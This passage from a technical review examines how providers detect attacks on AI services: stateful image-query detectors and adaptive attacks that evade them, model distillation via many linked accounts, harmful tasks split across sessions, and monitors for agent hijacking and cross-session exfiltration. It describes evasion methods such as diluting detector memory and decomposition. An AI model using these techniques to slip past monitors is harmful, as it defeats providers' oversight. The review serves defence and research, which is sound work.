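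Detection also changes the case for adversarial training. With Blacklight running, adversarial training stopped only 11 more black-box attacks out of 100, and that difference could partly be chance. If each attack counts as one input, the break-even reasoning of Raff and colleagues implies that about half of all inputs would have to be attacks for the training to be worthwhile. That share falls to about one percent if a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

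### Harmless queries that look alike

A detector that compares every query with those of all other users might mistake one customer's picture for another's. Eykholt and colleagues found no such false matches when they ran Blacklight on three test sets: 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, 4,890 recordings of spoken commands, and 117,577 photographs of landmarks. The last two sets were sensible choices because many people say the same command or photograph the same building. For photographs like those in the landmark set, the result suggests a false-match rate below about one in 39,000.

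But researchers build test sets from distinct items, while real traffic contains many repeats. People resend a file when a page fails to load, thousands of users may upload the same joke, and a security camera sends almost the same picture every second. An exact repeat would match all 50 hashes. The owner could handle exact repeats by returning the stored answer, which would give an attacker no new information. This wouldn't work for near-repeats, such as a picture that a phone has compressed again or consecutive frames of a video.

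In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested Blacklight on this sort of traffic. They prepared 100 series of 50 queries for each of four kinds of input. The table gives their ImageNet results for Blacklight, a version of Blacklight they retuned for accuracy, and their own detector.

| Kind of series | Flagged by Blacklight | Flagged by retuned Blacklight | Flagged by the new detector |
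|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Random photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with random noise added | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Stills from a camera | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight flagged nearly every series of camera stills. Retuning removed the false alarms but also let through more than half of the attacks. Developers usually choose the fingerprint and the threshold by trial and error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks more generally, and derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch. When Li and colleagues lowered Blacklight's threshold from 25 matches to 15 to catch attacks with larger changes, false positives rose to 0.74 percent. At that rate, a service with a million harmless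 queries a day would get 7,400 false alerts daily.

Comparing queries only in pairs makes false alarms more likely, according to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), because two harmless queries can be very similar. Lee and colleagues therefore look at a whole series. Their detector first collects similar queries, using a looser and more randomized comparison than Blacklight's. It then examines the model's scores for those queries in the order the queries arrived. An attacker chooses each input in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. For stills from a camera, the scores should vary without a trend.

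The detector tells these apart with the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether the values in a series depend on earlier ones. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the scores were unrelated. The detector raises an alert when the p-value is below 0.025. It needs at least 15 similar queries, and in the experiments it identified attacks within about 20 queries on small pictures and 45 on larger ones. This is fast enough to catch attacks that take hundreds of queries, but not one that succeeds in six.

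The paper reports that, in a mixed stream of attacks, photographs and camera stills, Blacklight had an average false-positive rate of 31 percent on small pictures and 42 percent on larger ones, compared with zero and six percent for the new detector. It defines that rate in two ways, so it isn't clear whether these are shares of the harmless queries or of the alerts. The counts in the table don't have this ambiguity, but they come from the new detector's own developers. The pictures of an approaching road sign that caused problems for PRADA would be a harder test than camera stills, because a classifier's confidence may rise steadily as the sign gets larger, and the detector could then mistake the car for an attacker.

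### Attackers who expect a detector

The main weakness of stateful detection is that an attacker who suspects it can make the queries less alike. Chen and colleagues tested attackers who disguised each query while trying to keep its answer informative. The most effective disguise they found succeeded in 76 percent of attempts and set off 97 alerts per success. A simpler detector that compared pixels directly would have raised only 12 alerts, so the trained encoder helped considerably. Li and colleagues tested attackers who added noise or shifted and rotated their pictures. Some of these attacks succeeded when Blacklight monitored the model without blocking queries, but Blacklight detected every successful one.

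These tests were too easy. In 2023, Ryan Feng and five co-authors showed that an attacker can learn from a detector's reactions how different queries must be to avoid detection, and adapt existing attacks to match. Lee and colleagues repeated this with 20 pictures from ImageNet and 20 from CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, two adapted attacks got past Blacklight for 35 and 55 percent of the pictures. On CIFAR-10, neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. Neither attack got past the first stage of the newer detector on either set. Lee and colleagues argue that this stage would also stop other adaptive attackers, but they report no attack designed to defeat the check on scores.

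The owner's response to an alert can give the attacker information. If the service rejects a flagged query, the sender learns at once that the query was too similar to an earlier one. Closing the account reveals less, and Chen and colleagues suggest waiting a random number of queries before doing so. They estimate that an attacker could learn at most about 5.6 bits about the encoder from each closed account, and would probably need thousands of accounts to learn enough. The delay reduces what the attacker learns but lets the attack continue for longer.

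Eykholt and colleagues tried a cruder way around the detector, mixing ordinary pictures in with the attack queries. At the highest share of ordinary pictures in their table, Blacklight's detections on the adversarially trained model fell from 93 to 75 for the white-box attack and from 87 to 67 for the black-box attack. The black-box drop may be smaller than it looks, because the wins and losses for that setting add up to 90 trials rather than 100, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With still more ordinary pictures, the attackers almost always succeeded.

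Dilution works by pushing earlier queries out of the detector's memory, so the result depends as much on the 50-query memory as on Blacklight. Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to store far more. A million fingerprints take up about two gigabytes, and search time hardly grows with their number. With a memory that large, an attacker would have to wait for the owner to clear it. If the owner did so once a day, the fastest attack in their tests would take about three years.

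Researchers disagree about what these results mean for the defence as a whole. Eykholt and colleagues think that reviewers use the adaptive attacker as a reason to reject any defence that isn't perfect, since a defence fails if even one new attack works. They cite two papers that a machine learning conference rejected in 2020. A reviewer of one paper suspected that the defence only made attacks harder to design. The developers of the other defence had already tested adaptive attacks and asked the reviewers to suggest a stronger one, but received no answer. Eykholt and colleagues take no position on whether either defence worked.

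Stateful detection is an awkward example for people who object to reviewers' suspicion of defenses, because the suspicion proved justified. Blacklight passed its developers' adaptive tests, and outsiders then found a better attack, so reviewers have good reason to keep asking for such tests. But the word "broken" covers both an attack that succeeds on every image with no extra queries and one that succeeds on a third of them after tens of thousands of queries. Owners deciding whether to install a detector need to know how much harder it makes an attack.

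### What delay and added cost are worth

Eykholt and colleagues argue that even when detection doesn't stop an adaptive attacker, it slows the attack and gives the owner time to respond. In their dilution experiment, successful attackers needed roughly 30 times as many rounds as before. Attackers also had to guess the length of the detector's memory. Guessing too low set off an alert, after which the owner could make the detector more sensitive or limit the attacker's queries, while guessing too high meant sending more queries than necessary.

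Chen and colleagues considered an attacker with a single account who knows exactly when each of the 97 alerts is about to occur and, before each one, waits until the stored queries have expired. If the owner keeps queries for 100 hours, the attack takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If the owner keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker has to send about 970,000, which would have cost roughly 1,500 dollars at Google's prices in 2019. Without the detector, the best attack they tried would have cost about 20 dollars. Storing the history would have cost the owner at most 14 cents per user each month.

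The better attack of 2023 suggests that these estimates are optimistic. In the ImageNet test by Lee and colleagues, if each failure counts as 50,000 queries, the two adapted attacks needed about 116,000 and 82,000 queries per success. Without a detector, they would have needed about 22,000 and 33,000. Blacklight therefore made the first attack use about five times as many queries and the second about two and a half times as many. At the 2019 price, a success would cost 174 or 123 dollars. That might deter someone trying to post a forbidden picture, but not a gang that expects to get thousands of fraudulent payments past a bank.

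Time may be worth more than money to the owner, because an attack that needs 100,000 queries instead of 20,000 gives an analyst longer to notice it, provided that someone reads the alerts. The estimates of a year or more also assume that the attacker has only one account or that the detector compares all accounts. If the detector keeps a separate history for each account, the attacker could accept the 97 alerts and use up 97 accounts instead, and the laboratories accused of distillation allegedly had thousands of accounts.

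A detector can also push attackers from the service to a surrogate model or a downloaded copy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect an attack prepared entirely offline, and recommend combining it with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered pictures made with several other models. In one test, this training reduced the success rate of pictures prepared on a surrogate from 74 to 14 percent, but raised the classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8 to 14.6 percent.

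## What to monitor across accounts, sessions and agents, and how to respond

An attacker who installs nothing still leaves the provider with records of a sign-up, a payment, network addresses, requests, and the answers or refusals. If the target is an agent, the provider can also log the tools it called and the notes it saved. Honest customers produce the same kinds of records, so the defender has to look for patterns across many entries.

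| Stage | Signal | Records needed | Innocent cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Inputs cover far more of the possible range than a customer's work requires | Account, time, input or its fingerprint | A customer testing the product before buying | Slow the account down and ask what it is for |
| Search for an evading input | Inputs cluster near the decision boundary | Fingerprint, full score, model version | Frames from a video | Return less detail, or delay the verdict |
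| Search for an evading input | Repeated refusals or blocks, each followed by a reworded attempt | Verdict, the filter that gave it, earlier attempts | A nurse whose question about overdoses the filter misreads | Limit retries |
| Model extraction | Many accounts share a payment method or network | Payment token, network address, client software | A university or an office | Review the accounts as a group |
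| Model extraction | Accounts send similar requests in step with one another | Exact times, prompt template, model requested | A company's scheduled jobs | Apply one limit to the whole group |
| Misuse split across sessions | Harmless requests that add up to a forbidden task | Request text, session, account, answers released | Students on the same course | Review the requests together before answering the next |
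| Hijack of an agent | A tool call that the user's request does not explain | User's request, origin of all other text, tool, arguments, result | An unusual but valid way of doing the job | Hold the call and ask the user |
| Persistence in an agent | A memory or configuration change after the agent reads outside text | Old and new content, origin, session | The user asked the assistant to remember something | Hold the change until someone approves it |

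The owner should log the full score even if customers see only a label, because a series of "blocked" verdicts does not show whether the inputs were getting closer to the boundary.

Storing all this is cheap. Suppose a service has a million accounts that each send 20 requests a day, and storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month. Recording the account, time, verdict and fingerprint for each request, at 500 bytes per request, takes 10 gigabytes a day, so a 30-day history costs $6 a month. Keeping the full text, at 10 kilobytes per exchange, takes 200 gigabytes a day, so a 30-day history costs $120 a month. Agent transcripts can be hundreds of times longer, and a searchable database costs more than plain storage, but analysing the records is still likely to cost more than keeping them.

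Privacy is the larger concern, because full conversations contain medical questions, business plans and other people's names, and payment and network data can tie them to a person. A thief who copies the history gets all of it. An owner can reduce the risk by keeping fingerprints for months and text for only a few days. But fingerprints that match near-copies will not reveal that three differently worded requests belong to one forbidden task. To detect misuse split up this way, the owner has to keep the text or a record that preserves most of its meaning.

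### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose 100 of the million accounts are probing the model. A detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 ordinary customers, so only about 8 percent of its alerts are correct. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, checking them all takes more than 180 hours. Closing every flagged account instead would shut out about eleven ordinary customers for each attacker.

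Attackers are so rare that even a detector with a small error rate raises more alerts about legitimate users than about attackers.

A second signal can help, even if it is useless by itself. Suppose 80 percent of probing accounts share a payment method or network with another suspicious account, compared with 2 percent of ordinary accounts.

| Rule for raising an alert | Attackers flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged | Alerts that are right |
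|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Second signal | 80 | 20,000 | 0.4% |
| Either signal | 98 | 21,000 | 0.5% |
| Both signals | 72 | 20 | 78% |

The calculation is easiest with odds. Before any alert, the odds that an account is probing are about 1 to 10,000. The first signal is 900 times as common among attackers as among ordinary customers (90 percent against 0.1 percent), and the second is 40 times as common, so

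odds after both signals = 1/10,000 × 900 × 40 = 3.6,

or 3.6 to 1, which is the 78 percent in the table.

Multiplying like this works only if the signals are independent within each group, and often they aren't. Many of the first detector's false alerts might come from university researchers testing the model from the same campus network. If 20 percent of the falsely flagged accounts share a network or payment method, instead of 2 percent, then 200 of them remain flagged and only 26 percent of the remaining alerts are correct. An owner can check for this by counting how often the second signal appears among alerts that analysts have dismissed.

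Requiring both signals also misses 18 attackers whom the first detector caught. Analysts may find some of them by searching for other accounts that use the payment card from a confirmed case.

### Linking accounts

Payment cards, network addresses and timing differ in how strongly they link accounts. Thousands of unrelated people can share a network address through a university or a privacy service, and one person can change addresses in seconds. A shared card is stronger evidence, though a company may legitimately pay for hundreds of accounts with one. In the distillation campaigns, Anthropic combined network addresses, request metadata and traits of the attackers' infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

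Such cooperation matters because the accounts were spread across Anthropic's service and the cloud platforms that resell it, so one provider's logs might hold only part of a campaign. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. This sharing also increases the privacy risk, since an honest customer wrongly linked to a campaign at one company can then come under suspicion at others.

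Correctly linking accounts may identify only an intermediary. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. The provider could close the network for breaking its terms, but could not conclude that everyone behind those accounts was copying the model. Anthropic does not report how many honest accounts its linking methods flagged, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its alerts were correct.

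### Harmful tasks split across sessions

In a decomposition attack, someone divides a forbidden task into requests that a model will answer separately, then combines the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps an attacker and whether a provider can detect it. The team generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 on biology that well-protected models refused and weaker models got wrong. A weak model then divided each question, sent the parts to a stronger model and assembled an answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly, while the attacker got 45 to 51 percent right with decomposition. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of those correct answers could have been guesses.

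The measure of detection was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A standard safety classifier that judged each request alone scored 0.60 on the divided questions, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks.

The researchers then gave the detector a memory for each user. It kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a history of as many as 400, and a language model judged them together. With Meta's Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model that they had already trained on such attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. An attacker can't push an early request out of this memory simply by sending harmless ones, a tactic that worked against the 50-query memories in the image tests. But harmless requests still made the alerts much less reliable.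 The method needs little storage and one extra model call, but it works only if the attacker stays with one account.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped that last condition. They built an attack in which a weaker model supervises stronger agents. Each agent gets a fresh conversation, which stands for a separate account. On a set of difficult security exercises, the supervisor solved none alone and 37 to 40 percent with the agents' help. At the same settings, a monitor that judged conversations one at a time caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation, but only about a fifth of these distributed attacks.

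Their own monitor works in four steps:

1. It gives each request a suspicion score.
2. It turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to a cluster of similar conversations from all accounts.
3. If one request looks very suspicious, or several moderately suspicious ones gather in a cluster, it passes the most suspicious together to a language model.
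4. That model decides whether to allow the current request.

The monitor added almost no delay to about 99 percent of requests because the last two steps are rare. The researchers hid the attacks among ordinary coding and web sessions and compared this monitor with the single-conversation monitor.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
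|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1 to 87.2% | 2.35 to 3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The clusters help, but these error rates are far too high for automatic blocking on a large service. At the rates in the last row, the monitor would flag 66 attackers and about 14,700 ordinary accounts among the million in the earlier example, so fewer than one alert in 200 would be correct. It would probably do worse, because attackers in that example are 100 times rarer than in the test. The test may also make the task look easier than it is, because its background traffic is ordinary coding, and professional security testers do legitimate work that resembles these attacks much more closely.

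For two months, six testers with full knowledge of the monitor attacked successive versions of it, using 1,159 user identities. They found that superficial changes could scatter related requests over neighbouring clusters, so Brown and colleagues made the monitor consult several clusters at once. Ambiguous old requests had also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of a prompt across accounts.

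A language model given the entire log can miss attacks that span several sessions. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested this on invented scenarios, 54 in each of two sets. The model's recall, the share of attacks it found, fell by about half on attacks that were visible only across sessions, even though the log easily fitted into its context. Recall fell less when the model read a buffer of the 50 most suspicious fragments instead of the full log. These results are preliminary, since the test was small and used models from only one company, and Azarafrooz works for a security firm. He also warns that in any such log, fragments that were harmless in separate sessions can combine into a prompt injection against the model that reads them.

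### When nothing connects the accounts

Suppose a forbidden task has three parts, A, B and C. An attacker may request them from three accounts, or three strangers may each want one. If the provider's records of requests, accounts and times are the same in both cases, it will make the same decisions. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the provider cannot tell the two cases apart by analysing those records better, because the attacker combines the answers elsewhere.

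They also work out what protection costs. Suppose ten honest users want part A for every attacker who does, and more want B and C. To stop half the attacks, the provider has to block requests for A half the time, which turns away five honest users on average. In general, if the attacker gets only one attempt and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from honest ones, the lowest success rate the provider can force is

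max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the expected number of honest requests it blocks and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In the example D is 10, because the cheapest course is to block the part that fewest honest users want.

Account history can help stop attacks while refusing fewer honest requests. In the data set that Sun and colleagues built, stopping every first attempt meant refusing 17.5 percent of honest requests for the same functions if honest users also came from new accounts, but 0.8 percent if they came from established, recognisable groups. This advantage depends on the attacker trying only once. Even with established groups and a 1 percent limit on wrongful refusals, attacks succeeded 37 percent of the time after two attempts and 92 percent after 16.

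Working detectors did worse than these ideal ones. The researchers tested them on 91 programming tasks that commercial models refused as a whole but answered in parts, along with 11,393 honest requests for the same parts. A detector was allowed to refuse at most 1 percent of the honest requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. On the main test, the best detector within both limits let through 97.6 percent of attacks.

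*TwinGate* (2026), one of the detectors, compares each request with earlier ones that have a similar purpose. It substantially outperformed rival defences in its developers' tests, but in the later study it blocked nothing at the chosen setting. Two of its developers, Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao, also worked on that study. Settings that met only the first limit refused 43 to 63 percent of unrelated requests.

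These results differ from the clustering monitor's success because honest users wanted different things in the two tests. Brown and colleagues hid attacks among unrelated coding work, so the attack fragments resembled one another more than they resembled that work. Sun and colleagues surrounded every fragment with honest requests for the same thing, and an adaptation of the clustering monitor then blocked nothing at its chosen setting. Neither mixture of attacks and honest requests came from a real provider's traffic. Clustering should work best on attack fragments that few honest customers would request, and badly on requests for ordinary programming help.

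### Judging what an agent does

Providers can learn more from monitoring what agents do than from the wording of requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors on about 6,200 simulated transcripts, including some in which a user divided up a harmful task and others in which a prompt injection arrived through a tool, such as in an email the agent had opened.

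One monitor judged whether the tasks in the conversation had a harmful purpose, and scored an AUC of 0.96 on divided tasks but only 0.52, close to chance, on injections. Another monitor received the same information but judged only the agent's current action, and scored 0.95 on divided tasks and 0.99 on injections. An injected email is still hostile text when the agent ignores it, so a monitor that judges the text cannot easily distinguish a failed attack from a successful one.

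The researchers also checked whether each alarm was timely, meaning that it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. On divided tasks, the monitor that judged actions flagged 94 percent of harmful transcripts, but its alarm was timely in only 43 percent, and the best monitor reached 50 percent. Most of the other alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. All these figures allow false alarms on up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts, which would mean up to 100,000 people on the service with a million accounts.

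With most of the models tested, the action monitors also raised false alarms on 28 to 48 percent of the conversations in which the agent refused the request at the first harmful step. An owner may want to count refusals as evidence that someone is looking for a way past the agent's safeguards, but a refusal leaves no harmful action to interrupt. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn against using these monitors to control live traffic. One language model wrote all the transcripts and simulated the tools, so the error rates on a real service could be quite different.

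The monitor needs the user's original request and the source of everything else in the agent's context to judge an action. NVIDIA recommends checking each tool call against that request and watching for agents that leave their expected sequence of steps, gain new privileges or open unusual resources.

A log of tool calls can still miss a theft that takes several sessions. In an example from Azarafrooz, an agent reads a secret in a configuration file, a later session summarises it as neutral prose in a weekly digest, and a third sends the digest out with a status update. By then nothing marks the text as secret. The information can also travel through a database row, a job queue or a file in a shared folder, none of which is part of the agent's memory. The remedy is data lineage, a record that follows each piece of text from its source through every summary and copy. But if every summary inherits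 the strictest label among its sources, many of the company's documents may end up labelled secret, and employees may start to ignore the label.

### Responses and what they cost honest users

How strongly to respond depends on how often the alert is right. If P is the chance that a flagged account is hostile, closing it is worthwhile when

benefit of stopping an attacker / harm of closing an honest account > (1 − P)/P.

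In the base-rate example, the right-hand side is about 11 with the first signal alone and 0.28 with both. A single weak signal therefore justifies a measure that the owner can easily reverse, such as slowing the account, but closing the account should usually wait for a second signal.

**Coarser outputs** reduce what each query reveals. Hiding the scores meant that copying the small models of 2016 took 20 to 100 times as many queries. But a bank may use those scores to decide which payments a person should check, and labels alone don't distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones. A seller of generated text can hide less, since the text is the product. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers, but it gives no results.

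**Rate limits** work only as well as the account linking behind them. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, an attack that needs 100,000 queries takes 100 days from one account but only one day from 100 accounts. A low limit also hurts honest customers with large batches of work. A limit on retries after a refusal is more precise, because most customers never reach it. It could also make a large difference, because in one of the tests by Sun and colleagues, a detector that had stopped every attack on the first attempt let through 99 percent after a single retry. A retry limit mainly affects people whose legitimate requests a filter misreads, such as the nurse in the table, so they need a way to appeal.

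**Identity checks** make new accounts harder to get, which makes all the other limits more effective. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts used most. The people these programmes exist to help, who have little money or an unusual need for access, now face more delay. Checking all users would also exclude people without accepted documents and deter those with good reason to stay anonymous, such as a journalist's source. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as one alternative. In principle, these could confirm that an anonymous person has not already opened an account, although criminals could still buy or borrow the credentials.

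**Delayed feedback** slows an attacker who needs each answer to choose the next input. The fastest attack on ImageNet described earlier took a median of 328 consecutive queries, which would take almost two weeks against an image filter that gave its verdicts once an hour. Someone uploading photographs might accept an hour's wait, but a shopper at a till or a chatbot user would not. The delay hardly affects model extraction when the attacker can write all the queries in advance.

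**Human review** suits cases where a mistake would be serious, such as closing a large customer's account or letting an agent make a payment. It is slow and lets strangers read private conversations. Using both signals in the base-rate example reduces the cases to review from 1,090 to 92, which saves about 165 hours of work and exposes fewer customers' conversations. Too many approval requests are also a problem, because someone who has to approve 50 tool calls a day may stop reading them.

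**Changing the model** can block attack inputs that only narrowly got past the old version, but customers then have to retest whatever they built on that version. Adversarial training is a larger change that also lowers accuracy. Raff and colleagues put the computation it requires at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training, and the owner has to repeat it at each retraining. They cite a survey in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to such work. For a company whose model faces few attacks, a retry limit or a check on payments is likely to be the better investment.

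### Offline work and the checks that remain

None of these measures covers work on the attacker's own computer. An attacker refining an input on a surrogate model may leave no trace in the provider's log for months, so a lack of activity there is not evidence that the attacker has given up. An analyst might connect the old queries with the final input, but only if the provider has kept its customers' histories for that long.

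A company that builds a product on an open-weight model may see only the attacker's last tests. It can prepare by attacking its own product with inputs developed on the public model and fixing the weaknesses this reveals. NVIDIA also recommends training models to resist attacks that transfer from other models. Limiting what a wrong answer can trigger also helps, because it works wherever the attacker prepared the input.

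Defenders still need to look for lasting changes wherever an attacker's input can change what the system stores. If an agent can run code or edit settings, they need the usual checks on files, configurations and outside connections as well as query logs.

The owner should record which account supplied each training example and when, so that retraining can exclude everything from accounts that later prove hostile. NVIDIA suggests monitoring data collection for spikes, unusually frequent contributors, and items whose embeddings look out of place. These records don't help against a backdoor in a model downloaded from a public repository. In that case, the owner depends on knowing who published the model and being able to replace it.

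For memories and document stores, the most useful thing to record is the source of each entry. If an agent had saved a summary of the malicious forum post in NVIDIA's example, the summary could preserve the instruction in different words after the post was deleted, and a search for the original text would not find it. With a record of sources, the owner could trace the post to the summary.
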